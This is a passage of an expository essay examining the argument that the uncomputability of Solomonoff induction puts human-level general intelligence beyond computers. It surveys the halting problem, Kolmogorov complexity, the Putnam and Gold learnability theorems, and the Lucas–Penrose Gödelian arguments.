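# Does the uncomputability of ideal induction put human-level general intelligence out of reach for computers?

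## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Induction is reasoning from what a person has seen to what they have not seen yet, such as from past winters to the next one or from the start of a series to its continuation. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a test in which the examiner shows the letters a, d, g, j and asks for the next one, which is m. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out a general rule for problems of this kind. A learner who follows the rule considers every hypothesis that a computer program could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and in the long run learns any pattern that a program can generate. Theorists call this Solomonoff induction, and "ideal induction" is a shorter name for it.

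No computer can run the rule, however fast the computer is. Some people conclude that computers will never reach human-level general intelligence either, meaning the ability to learn and carry out about the range of intellectual tasks that people can, about as well as they do. Their argument has two premises:

1. No computer can carry out ideal induction.
2. Human-level general intelligence requires ideal induction.
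3. Therefore no computer can have human-level general intelligence.

The argument is logically valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. Premise 1 is a theorem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, proves in a few lines that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. The dispute is over premise 2, which has no such proof.

Premise 2 is appealing partly because of the word "general". Every computable learner misses some pattern that ideal induction would catch, and it can seem that a truly general intelligence shouldn't miss any. The premise also gets some of its appeal from a habit of thought within artificial intelligence (AI). An essay in the online journal Glass Bead criticises strains of the field that equate intelligence with predictive induction and then define prediction in terms of compressing data. Accepting that equation brings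 a reader close to premise 2 but doesn't establish it, because even if intelligence is prediction, it doesn't follow that human-level intelligence is perfect prediction.

### What premise 2 implies about people

People have human-level general intelligence by definition, so premise 2 implies that people carry out ideal induction. Together with premise 1, this implies that human brains do something no computer can do. The brain would then be a counterexample to the physical Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a computer can simulate every physical process to any desired accuracy.

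That is a strong conclusion to draw from a premise about learning. It could still be true. Legg and Hutter say that if people performed above the limit of any feasible machine, this would prove that something incomputable goes on in them. Someone who asserts premise 2 without demonstrating such performance has assumed the result.

In July 2025, the pseudonymous ICBTheory argued on the forum Hacker News, in *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)*, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible because many real-world problems, especially social ones, have no description shorter than themselves, so no finite algorithm can learn them. One reader replied, "How is your brain doing it then?" *The infinite choice barrier*, a post about the same theory on the forum LessWrong, accepts that people must be able to do something algorithms can't. It says that algorithms compute decidable problems,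 while "Humans decide non-computable ones", though they may still be wrong. But a program can also give an answer to any question if it is allowed to make mistakes. To show that people can do something programs can't, someone would have to show that people are reliably right where no program can be.

A defender can retreat to a weakened premise 2:

*Human-level general intelligence requires something so close to ideal induction that it too is uncomputable or unaffordable.*

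People no longer have to be ideal learners. If the nearby thing is uncomputable, brains still do something that computers can't, so part of the old consequence survives. If it is merely unaffordable, the consequence goes away entirely: the brain may be as computable as a pocket calculator, and the trouble is that nobody could pay for the computation that reproduces its abilities. (Evolution, on this view, already paid.)

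This retreat weakens the argument, though. Premise 1 is a theorem about ideal induction and doesn't automatically apply to methods close to it. The defender now has to show separately that such a method is uncomputable or needs a prohibitive amount of resources, and also that people need it. The resource claim also has to fit the fact that a human brain, once grown, runs on the energy from a few meals a day. And if the objection is only about resources, the conclusion shrinks from "no computer" to "no computer that anyone could practically build and run".

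### Programs, and a question no program can settle

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device now called a Turing machine. It has a tape of unlimited length, divided into cells that each hold one symbol, and a head that sits over one cell at a time. A finite table of rules, which is essentially a program, determines what the machine does at each step. Depending on its current state and the symbol under the head, the machine either writes a symbol and moves the head one cell left or right, or stops.

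One of these machines, the universal machine, can run any program stored in its memory and is the ancestor of every laptop. Big Questions Online's *What Did Turing Establish About the Limits of Computers* (2013) recounts that Turing came up with it to prove that a certain kind of decision-machine could not exist. He wasn't thinking about electronic computers, which followed a little over a decade later.

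A function is computable if some program calculates it correctly for every input and always finishes after finitely many steps. Describing a task precisely doesn't guarantee that such a program exists. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) makes this point in response to the computer pioneer John von Neumann, whom it quotes boasting that he could build a machine to do anything a sceptic could precisely describe.

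The standard counterexample to von Neumann is the halting problem: given a program and an input, say whether the program will ever stop. The task is perfectly precise, and Turing's method shows that no program performs it. In modern wording the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose someone has written a program H which takes the text of any program, together with any input, and always reports correctly whether that program would stop on that input.
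2. Use H as a component of a new program, D. Given the text of a program P, D runs H to find out whether P would stop with its own text as input. If H reports "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H reports "runs forever", D stops at once.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H reports that D stops, D loops forever. If H reports that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so nobody can have written H.

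Premise 1 stems from a problem facing any learner that weighs every program as a hypothesis. Some programs run forever without producing a prediction, and no general method can identify all of them in advance.

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, connects Turing's proof, which is about Turing machines, to premise 1, which is about computers. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, state it as the claim that a Turing machine can compute any function that an idealised human could compute by following a mechanical procedure. It's a thesis rather than a theorem because "mechanical procedure" is an informal notion, and mathematicians can't prove things about informal notions. The evidence for it is that the usual models of computation, once they are powerful enough, can all compute the same functions. *Fundamental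 Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) makes this point for languages such as C and Python, assuming unlimited time and memory, and adds that AI systems are computable functions too, because they are compositions of functions written in such languages. Premise 1 therefore applies to neural networks as well.

The thesis concerns people who follow rules with pencil and paper. It implies nothing about what their brains do at other times, and a proof that a function is uncomputable doesn't by itself show whether a brain computes it.

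At least one argument that AGI is impossible does not rely on uncomputability. Landgrebe and Smith hold that AGI is mathematically impossible because nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions for a complex system like the brain. They explicitly do not claim that the dynamics of such a system would be uncomputable once known. Neither refuting premise 2 nor proving premise 1 would therefore affect their argument.

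### Uncomputable, limit computable, intractable

"A computer can't do it" can mean several different things, and much of the plausibility of the argument about ideal induction comes from conflating them.

An app store might want a checker that takes any app and reports whether some sequence of taps would make it freeze forever. For idealised phones with unlimited memory, this problem is *uncomputable*, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every app. Faster chips or more research won't change that.

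A quantity is *limit computable* if a program can approach it through successive guesses, even if there is no way to tell how close the current guess is. One example is the length of the shortest program that prints a particular photograph, which is called the photograph's Kolmogorov complexity. A program can estimate this length by running all the candidates shorter than its current estimate side by side, a few steps of each at a time, and lowering the estimate whenever one of them prints the photograph. The estimate eventually becomes exactly right, but there is no way to tell when, because some shorter candidate is always still running and might yet print the photograph.

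Kolmogorov complexity, the halting problem and ideal induction are all uncomputable but limit computable. The halting problem is limit computable because an algorithm can start with the answer "runs forever" and change it if the program stops. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, predicts by ideal induction and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that by default AIXI isn't even limit computable, although Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, found limit computable agents that come arbitrarily close to it.

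Perfect chess is computable but *intractable*, meaning that a program could solve it in principle but the computing time needed grows too fast. The game has finitely many positions, so a program could work through them all and then never make a mistake, but no realistic machine could run it. Hutter (2003) remarks in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing resources would make optimal chess trivial, but not driving a car, since nobody has defined that problem well. His computable version of AIXI shows how little can be gained in practice by removing uncomputability. It competes with all agents whose programs are at most *l* bits long and take at most time *t*, but its computation time is of the order *t* · 2^*l*, which doubles with every additional bit of program length allowed.

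Approximating the answer, or solving only the cases people care about, may work for either an intractable or an uncomputable problem, but a bigger computer helps only with an intractable one. The phrase "uncomputable or unaffordable" in the weakened premise 2 covers both, so anyone defending the premise has to say which they mean.

### One rule, infinitely many cases

A rule can be uncomputable only if it covers infinitely many cases. Any single program either halts or doesn't, so a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" correctly answers whether it halts. Not knowing which of the two is right doesn't make the question uncomputable. For a thousand programs, or a billion, a program could print the right answers from a long enough table. Turing proved that no single program can answer correctly for every program.

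A program can also be very good at the halting problem without solving it in every case. A checker that answers "stops", "runs forever" or "don't know" can be correct whenever it gives one of the first two answers, and programmers can keep extending it so that it answers "don't know" less often. The proof shows that some undecided cases will always remain, but not that anyone will ever run into them.

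This leaves a gap in premise 2. Every computable learner fails on some pattern, but that doesn't imply that it fails on language, carpentry or contract law. A commenter in ICBTheory's thread argued that humans have never made near-optimal decisions on infinitely many tasks, since they don't do infinitely many tasks. A defender of premise 2 would have to show that the patterns computers must fail to learn include some that people need and do learn.

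### Which tasks count

Much depends on what human-level general intelligence covers. Leike describes the goal as a machine that can learn to do all the tasks humans can do, at least as well as humans do them. Read strictly, that is a higher bar than any single person clears, since no one can do everything that humans collectively can. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, sets the bar lower, at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Both definitions compare machines with people, and neither mentions success on every conceivable task.

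Genewein and colleagues call the all-tasks extreme "Universal AI" and clearly distinguish it from AGI. They measure it by average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. The agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, is uncomputable. They place superintelligence between the human level and AIXI, and require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. These are definitions, so they can't prove that anyone will build such systems. But they make clear that human-level intelligence is different from the theoretical maximum, and premise 1 is a theorem only about the maximum.

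*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that a claim about general intelligence is ill-posed unless it specifies the tasks, how much each one counts, the standard of performance and the resource budget. This approach can be applied to premise 2 without accepting the whole framework. If the tasks are all computable patterns and the standard is to learn every one, premise 2 is close to true by definition, but there's no reason to think that people meet that standard either. If the tasks are the ones people actually manage, people pass, but premise 2 then needs evidence. One participant in the Hacker News thread instead denied that human intelligence is general at all. That position is consistent, but it doesn't support the conclusion, because a proof that computers can't have a kind of intelligence that people also lack doesn't put human-level intelligence out of reach for computers.

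## 1960–1978: Ideal induction is defined and proved uncomputable

Solomonoff first described his results at a conference at Caltech in 1960, according to History of Information's *Solomonoff Begins Algorithmic Information Theory*, and published the full theory in two papers in 1964. He wanted to predict how a long string of symbols would continue, and he thought that every problem of induction could take this form. For example, if someone records each rainy day as 1 and each dry day as 0, forecasting whether it will rain tomorrow means predicting the next bit in the string.

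In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) proposed four models but was not certain that they were all equivalent, and he admitted that he had few rigorous results. Leonid Levin, a student of the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov, supplied a rigorous framework around 1970, and theorists now mostly use his version.

### From programs to predictions

The rule needs a universal machine, which reads a program as a string of bits and prints its output one bit at a time, without ever erasing anything. To predict the next bit of some data, an ideal learner would do the following:

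1. Run every possible program on the machine.
2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−*n*), where *n* is its length in bits, so that every additional bit halves the weight.
3. Discard every program whose output contradicts the data.
4. Let the remaining programs vote on the next bit, each with its own weight.

The weight 2^(−*n*) is the probability of writing that particular program by tossing a coin for each bit. Solomonoff's prior, the probability that the rule gives to a string *x* before any data arrive, is therefore the probability that a machine fed with coin tosses prints something beginning with *x*. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, write it as

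M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|)

where the sum covers the programs *p* whose output begins with *x*, and |*p*| is the length of *p*. (Only the bits that the machine needs in order to print *x* count as part of *p*. Otherwise useless bits at the end would turn one program into many.) The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(*x*1)/M(*x*), where *x*1 is the string *x* with a 1 added at the end.

A toy example with three programs shows how the weights shift. Two of the programs come from *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022), but the lengths here are invented.

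| Program | Length | Weight | Share before any data | Share after 00 | Share after ten 0s and a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 3 bits | 32/256 | 78% | 97% | 0% |
| Print 0 and 1 in turn forever | 5 bits | 8/256 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Print ten 0s, then 1 forever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 2% | 3% | 100% |

All three programs start with 0, so a first 0 changes nothing. The learner then gives another 0 a probability of 33/41, or 80%, because only the alternating program predicts a 1. A second 0 eliminates that program. Eight more zeros leave the surviving programs with 97% and 3% of the weight, since both predicted all eight. If the eleventh bit is a 1, the learner has made a bad mistake, but that bit eliminates the shortest program and leaves the longest with all the weight.

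The real rule uses infinitely many programs. Some use part of the coin tosses as a source of randomness, so the prior also covers hypotheses such as "each bit has a 70% chance of being 1". Others print a few bits and then run forever without printing more, and because of the halting problem, nobody can exclude all of these in advance. Those that stop printing after *x* add weight to M(*x*) but not to M(*x*0) or M(*x*1), so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 can add up to less than 1. Solomonoff rescaled them to add up to 1.

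### The convergence theorem

In 1978 Solomonoff proved a bound on the rule's errors when the data come from a program of *K* bits, which may use random numbers. The error at each step is the difference between the rule's probability for a 1 and the true probability. The squares of these errors, added up over an infinite run and averaged over all the data the program might produce, total at most (ln 2 / 2) · *K*, or about 0.347 per bit of the program. For a 1,000-bit program, which is as long as 125 characters of plain text, the expected total is at most about 347.

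The constant follows from a short argument. The source is one of the hypotheses in the rule's mixture, with a weight of at least 2^(−*K*), so the rule never gives any string less than 2^(−*K*) times its true probability. A forecaster's penalty for each bit is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that came up. Sterkenburg shows that the total penalty depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the whole string. The rule's total penalty is therefore at most *K* ln 2 more than that of a forecaster who knows the source, however long the string grows. By a standard inequality, the expected excess penalty at each step is at least twice the squared error, so the total expected squared error is at most (*K* ln 2)/2.

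An infinite sum of squares can stay finite only if the squares shrink towards zero, so the rule's probabilities converge on the true ones. If the source has no randomness, the rule incurs a penalty of at least ln 2 each time it gives the correct bit a probability of one half or less. This can happen at most *K* times, or 1,000 times for a 1,000-bit source.

The theorem doesn't limit how late the errors can come. A version of the third program in the table that printed a trillion zeros before its first 1 would be only slightly longer, since a trillion has a short description.

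Statistical methods usually assume something about the data, for instance that the observations are independent or that each depends only on the last few. Solomonoff's rule makes no such assumptions, but it does assume that the source of the data is computable. Hutter (2001), in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, describes the source as unknown except that it is a Turing-computable probabilistic environment. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are".

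### Kolmogorov complexity

The smallest possible value of *K* for a given source is the source's Kolmogorov complexity. Solomonoff introduced this quantity before Kolmogorov did, as an auxiliary concept while developing his prior, according to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*. Kolmogorov published it independently in 1965, and the American mathematician Gregory Chaitin did so in 1969.

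No program can compute a string's complexity for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first with a complexity above a million bits. The second program would consist of the first plus a few extra lines, perhaps 10,000 bits altogether. Yet it would print a string that, by assumption, no program shorter than a million bits can print.

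The uncomputability of Kolmogorov complexity doesn't quite prove that no computer can carry out ideal induction, though people often cite it as the reason. A learner has to produce predictions, and a program might produce the right ones without computing any string's complexity. Premise 1 therefore needs an argument that no program can produce those predictions.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam published such an argument in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's papers. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted an inductive logic with a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam treated the formula as the design of a learning machine, and in a radio lecture he presented his proof as showing that a "cleverest possible" learning machine can't exist. In 2018 Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal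 Learning Machine*, traced the argument's consequences for Carnap's programme and then for Solomonoff's rule.

The method is easiest to see on a simple predictor. Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, sets the probability that the next bit is 1 at (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). Let the predictor bet on the more probable bit, and on 1 if there is a tie. An adversary works out each bet and supplies the opposite bit:

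| Bits so far | Probability of 1 | Bet | Bit supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The adversary produces 010101..., a pattern that a child would spot after a few bits, but Laplace's rule predicts every bit wrong.

The obvious repair is to keep one tally of what has followed a 0 and another of what has followed a 1, and to apply Laplace's formula to the tally for the most recent bit. This predictor soon learns to predict 010101... But the adversary can again make every prediction wrong, this time with 001 followed by 0011 repeated forever, which is hardly a more difficult pattern.

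No repair can make a computable predictor learn every computable sequence. The adversary runs the predictor and flips its answer, so the adversary's procedure is computable whenever the predictor is. Every computable predictor, whether or not it uses probabilities, therefore has at least one computable sequence that it never learns.

Putnam held that an adequate inductive method should be computable and should eventually detect every computable pattern. He included the second requirement because he thought human inductive practice already meets it. That belief is close to premise 2 and predates the current dispute about AI by decades. His example was the hypothesis that the objects at prime-numbered positions in a series are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and that he would consider only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of preceding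 ones. Putnam insisted that existing scientific methods could establish the law about primes.

Putnam was surely right that people could discover a pattern of primes, but a computable learner can also discover it if the pattern is among its hypotheses. The example shows that people can learn one computable pattern beyond those Carnap was concerned with, which is far from showing that they can learn every computable pattern.

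Putnam also proposed a method of his own, in which scientists keep thinking up hypotheses and always accept the earliest one on their list that fits the data so far. This method will eventually settle on any true computable hypothesis, provided that someone proposes it. Sterkenburg, building on earlier work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, points out that no program can list all the computable hypotheses without including some defective ones that never deliver a prediction. If scientists can supply a complete list without defective ones, then human imagination does something uncomputable, and Putnam gave no evidence that it does. A formula like Carnap's would also do just as well as Putnam's method if it were given the same list. Putnam's argument therefore proves a limit on computable learners but gives no reason to think that people escape it.

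### Premise 1

Solomonoff had already noted in 1964 that one of his models, a mixture of all computable probability distributions, was not itself computable. Putnam's construction gives a proof for the rule in its modern form. Leike and Hutter set it out in a few lines:

1. Suppose that some program computes the rule's predictions.
2. Build a sequence against it, always supplying a bit to which the rule gives a probability of at most one half. This procedure is a program, so the sequence is computable. Let the shortest program for it have *K* bits.
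3. The rule has given the first *t* bits of the sequence a probability of at most 2^(−*t*), since it has multiplied together *t* numbers that are each no larger than one half.
4. The rule must also give those bits a probability of at least 2^(−*K*), because the program that prints them is in its sum.
5. As soon as *t* is larger than *K*, both of these can't be true. So no program computes the rule's predictions.

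If *K* were 1,000, the contradiction would arrive by bit 1,001.

Putnam's construction takes any computable prediction rule and produces a computable sequence that the rule predicts very badly. Laplace's rule is a good computable predictor that has this weakness on some sequences. Solomonoff's rule can't do that badly on any computable sequence, so no program can compute it.

In a 2009 abstract, Solomonoff claims that the incomputability of his method "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction", and he mentions its use in a very strong AI system. The abstract appears in *Abstracts of Selected Publications of Ray Solomonoff*.

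### Gold's theorem

E. Mark Gold (1967), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, studied a more forgiving test than predicting every next bit. A learner sees a sequence piece by piece and, after each piece, outputs a program as its current guess. It can change its guess any number of times, provided that it eventually settles on one correct program. It does not have to detect that it has succeeded. Gold's work implies that no computable learner can pass this test on every computable function.

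The proof again uses an adversary. At any point, the data could continue with zeros forever or with ones forever. A successful learner would have to end up with a different program for each continuation, so in at least one case it would have to drop its current guess. The adversary simulates both continuations side by side until it finds a stretch of bits that makes the learner change its guess. It adds that stretch to the data and repeats the search from there. The resulting sequence is computable, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

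Gold also had a positive result, which matters at least as much for premise 2. A computable learner can pass the test on all *primitive recursive* functions. Roughly, these are the functions a programmer can calculate using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins. Such programs always finish, so the learner can go through a list of them and keep the first one that fits the data. The class covers arithmetic, prime numbers, perfect chess, and practically every calculation anyone has ever needed to run. A pattern outside it takes so long to compute that the running time exceeds 2^*n* again and again, as well as 2^(2^*n*) and every taller tower of exponents.

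These theorems support premise 2 only if people learn patterns of that extravagant kind. It's hard to see what would count as evidence that they do, since nobody could check more than the first few terms. A defender of the weakened premise 2 can fairly point out that searching a list of all loop programs would take absurdly long, but neither Putnam's theorem nor Gold's is about computing time.

The obstacle arises only when one program has to handle infinitely many cases, as with the halting problem. For any finite list of computable patterns, some computable learner can learn them all.

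### Is Solomonoff's rule the best possible learner?

Since no computable learner can be universal, the best alternative might be a slightly uncomputable one that is at least as good as any rival. Levin's version of the theory seems to provide this, and Sterkenburg's analysis is mainly about whether it does.

Levin widened the class of candidates from priors that a program can compute to priors that a program can approach from below, by producing better and better lower bounds. Solomonoff's prior belongs to this class because a program can run all other programs in parallel and add 2^(−|*p*|) to its total whenever one of them, *p*, finishes printing *x*. The prior also does at least as well as each other member of the class on any data, up to a fixed difference in total logarithmic penalty. If these priors represented all possible learning machines, Solomonoff's rule would be the cleverest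 possible one, and Putnam would have been wrong.

Sterkenburg objects that a learner has to make predictions, and a prediction is the ratio M(*x*1)/M(*x*). The program's estimates of both numbers rise as it runs, so its estimate of the ratio may rise or fall and is not always a lower bound.

He uses Putnam's original proof to show that no other method of calculation avoids this. Suppose a program could approach the rule's predictions from below. An adversary could then write zeros until the program's lower bound on the probability of another zero passes one half. This must happen eventually, because the rule learns the all-zeros sequence. The adversary then writes a 1 and repeats the process forever. The resulting sequence is computable, but the rule gives a probability below one half to each of its infinitely many 1s. This contradicts the theorem that the rule learns every computable sequence.

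Putnam's argument applies unchanged if we admit all limit computable learners as candidates, a class that includes Solomonoff's rule. For any limit computable predictor, there is a limit computable sequence that it never learns. Sterkenburg finds the same at every higher level of this hierarchy of uncomputability, and he concludes that there can be no universal learning machine.

This undermines the intuition that made premise 2 attractive, which was that a truly general intelligence shouldn't miss any pattern. Ideal induction misses patterns too, so if missing one ruled out general intelligence, even a brain that carried out ideal induction wouldn't qualify. Anyone who thinks a general intelligence can miss uncomputable patterns but no computable ones has to explain why the line belongs there.

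### Which universal machine?

"Ideal induction" also refers to infinitely many different rules. A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, just as the length of software depends on the programming language, so each universal machine has its own prior.

Solomonoff knew about this and proved what theorists now call the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can run programs written for any other if it first reads an interpreter, a program that translates between the two. The complexity of a string therefore differs between two machines by at most a constant. *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2000) points out that this constant does not depend on the string.

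The constant can be large. If the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, a source with a 1,000-bit program on one machine may need 11,000 bits on the other, and the guaranteed limit on total squared error rises from about 347 to about 3,800. The constant has no upper limit across all machines, because someone can always design a machine that needs a longer interpreter. Sterkenburg notes that the ratio between the probabilities two such priors assign to a given string can take any value.

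Neth illustrates the problem with strings like those in the table above. The program "print 0 forever" is shorter than "print ten 0s, then 1 forever" on a natural machine, but longer on a machine that he calls "gruesome". (The word alludes to "grue", the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour, which applies to green things already observed and blue things not yet observed.) Learners using either machine are carrying out ideal induction, but swapping the invented lengths of 3 and 8 bits is enough to make the one using the gruesome machine 97% confident, after ten zeros, that the next bit will be a 1.

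Defenders reply that the disagreement disappears with enough data. It is a theorem that both rules converge on the true probabilities for any computable source, and therefore on each other. Neth's main objection is that this convergence fails for computable approximations. Sterkenburg adds that for any two of Levin's rules, there are some sequences on which their predictions never converge. Those sequences can't be computable, because both rules learn all the computable ones.

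Another reply is to require a natural machine. Under one proposal, a machine is natural if some agreed reference machine has a short interpreter for it, but someone still has to choose the reference machine.

Sterkenburg also concludes that the convergence theorem doesn't support the common view that the rule succeeds because it favors simplicity. The theorem requires only that every computable hypothesis have some positive weight, not that simpler ones have more. A learner with quite different positive weights would have the same long-run guarantee, with a different constant for each source.

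Early predictions depend almost entirely on the weights. People often have to learn from a handful of examples, and a limit of 347 on the total error guarantees very little over so few. A learner that does well this early does so because of its inductive bias, the assumptions that lead it to prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. For Solomonoff's rule, that bias comes from the choice of machine. The proof of premise 1 doesn't rule out a computable learner with the same bias as a person.

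## 1961–2006: Arguments that human reasoning cannot be computed

Premise 2 implies that people can do something no computer can. Putnam's diagonal argument gave no reason to believe this, but other philosophers have tried to prove it from mathematical logic. If one of their proofs worked, premise 2 would at least be worth taking seriously.

### Turing's reply to the mathematical objection

Turing (1950) had already discussed this idea in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, calling it the mathematical objection. Any computer that answers yes-or-no questions will answer at least one wrongly or not at all. In his example, the computer is given a description of a machine and asked whether that machine will ever answer "yes" to anything. The computer must fail if the two machines are related in a certain way. According to the objection, the human intellect has no such limitation.

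Turing's short answer was that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect is free of the limits that apply to machines. He still took the objection seriously, because people do feel superior when they see a machine give an answer that must be wrong. But he replied that people often give wrong answers too, and that outdoing one machine doesn't mean outdoing all of them, since another machine may be able to answer the question the first got wrong.

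### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas thought he could supply the missing proof. His paper *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961) used a theorem about formal systems that the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of proof so exact that a machine can check every step. For any consistent system that covers simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a formula that in effect means "this system cannot prove this formula". If the system proved the formula, it could also prove that such a proof exists, and it would contradict itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove the formula, and since that is what the formula means, the formula is true.

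Lucas's argument goes like this:

1. A machine has finitely many parts and works by definite rules. Someone could write down its built-in assumptions as axioms and its operations as rules of proof, so the statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and covers arithmetic, it has a Gödel formula, which the machine can't produce as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the formula is true.
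4. So the person can do something that the machine can't, and the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.
5. The same goes for any other machine that anyone proposes.

An engineer could add the formula to the machine as a new axiom, but that would make it a different machine with a new Gödel formula. Even a machine that kept adding such formulas forever would do so by some finite rule, and Gödel's method would apply to the whole machine, including that rule. Lucas thinks this also answers Turing, because a person who is a machine must be one particular machine, so nobody has to beat all machines at once.

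Turing's theorem is easier to prove than Gödel's and applies directly to machines. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), Lucas explained that he had preferred Gödel's because it was also connected with questions about truth.

If the argument works, it supports premise 2. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* points out, it would also refute the view that someone could in principle build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as people. Human-level general intelligence would then be out of reach for computers whether or not ideal induction is computable.

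### Can people know that they are consistent?

Step 3 goes beyond what Gödel proved. He showed that *if* the system is consistent, its formula is true. The machine can prove this conditional too, as Putnam noted in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper. To get further than the machine, a person has to know that the machine is consistent. If the person is that machine, this means knowing that their own reasoning is consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

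Lucas knew about this problem, which he credits to the logician Hartley Rogers. He replies that a mind can step outside any formal system and argue informally that the system is consistent, and that people have to assume their own consistency if thought is to be possible. But an assumption can be indispensable and still false, and informal insight into consistency has failed before. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense thinking and turned out to be contradictory.

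C. H. Whiteley, another early critic, wrote in *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962) that Lucas's argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". He offered a sentence along these lines: "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can assert it without trouble, but Lucas would make it false by asserting it. Nobody concludes from this that the rest of us have a kind of mind that he lacks, so it's unclear why a machine's difficulty with its own Gödel formula should show anything deeper.

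### Reasoning that makes mistakes

Gödel's theorem applies only to consistent systems, and people contradict themselves. Putnam suggested to Lucas in conversation that people may be inconsistent machines. Lucas answers that an inconsistent system can prove anything, while people are selective about what they assert and withdraw a contradiction when they notice it. He regards human inconsistencies as occasional malfunctions. He says that a machine that made mistakes and corrected them would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

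That last claim is wrong for the simple program that makes the halting problem limit computable, which answers "runs forever" for each program until that program stops. A Gödel formula is equivalent to the claim that a certain search for a proof will run forever, so the guessing program accepts every true Gödel formula from the beginning and never withdraws it. It also accepts many false claims for a while, and it never indicates which of its current answers are final. No formal system has exactly its final answers as theorems, so step 1 of Lucas's argument doesn't hold for it.

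Lucas could fairly object that the program's method is guesswork, whereas mathematicians have insight. But mathematicians trust their axioms partly because nobody has derived a contradiction from them so far, and the program does something similar.

### Penrose's versions

The British physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). Lucas had written about single minds, but Penrose wrote about the community of mathematicians. He argued that because mathematicians can convince one another by proof, any algorithms they all use to judge what is true must be roughly equivalent. Such a shared algorithm would have a Gödel formula, which mathematicians could see to be true if they knew the algorithm and knew that it was sound, meaning that it never endorses a falsehood. They could fail to see this only if the algorithm were so obscure that nobody could ever recognise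 its soundness. Penrose found that impossible to believe, because mathematicians build their results from simple steps that anyone can in principle check.

*Shadows of the Mind* (1994) restates the argument in terms of halting. Suppose a program A captures every method that mathematicians can know to be sound for showing that a computation never stops, and A stops only when it has shown this. Let K be a program that takes the text of any program and uses A to test whether that program would run forever on its own text. If K stopped when given its own text, A would have produced the false result that K doesn't stop. Since A is sound, K runs forever on its own text. Mathematicians can follow this reasoning, but A cannot reach the result, so A doesn't capture all their methods.

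Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use an algorithm that they can know to be sound. This is more cautious than Lucas's conclusion, and it allows that they might use an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they can't recognise as sound. Putnam raised the second possibility in his 1994 review of the book, arguing that a program that simulated a mathematician's brain might be far too long and complicated for any mathematician to understand, let alone verify.

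Penrose replied that mathematicians do make mistakes but can correct them by their own standards, and that his argument is about what those standards would eventually establish. He also thought natural selection was very unlikely to have produced a sound algorithm for advanced mathematics whose soundness we could not recognise, since proving theorems did not help our ancestors survive.

The first answer assumes the point in dispute, that these standards never endorse a falsehood if followed far enough. As for the second, evolution only needed to produce a general ability to learn and reason, which people later applied to mathematics. Penrose agrees that selection favoured general understanding, but argues that this understanding is uncomputable and proposes a physical basis for it in the brain.

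The logician Solomon Feferman corrected several technical errors in the book in 1995, though he did not think they defeated the main argument. He objected more broadly that formal systems describe finished proofs, while mathematicians find proofs by trial and error, analogy and insight. A theorem about what a formal system can prove is therefore a poor guide to how a mind works.

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers singled out in 1995 as the more interesting one. It avoids the need to inspect a huge program and verify it:

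1. Suppose that I know I am sound, and suppose that my mathematical reasoning is equivalent to some system F.
2. Then F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added statement "I am F".
3. So I can conclude that the Gödel formula of F′ is true.
4. But under these suppositions I can prove only what F′ proves, and F′ can't prove its own Gödel formula.
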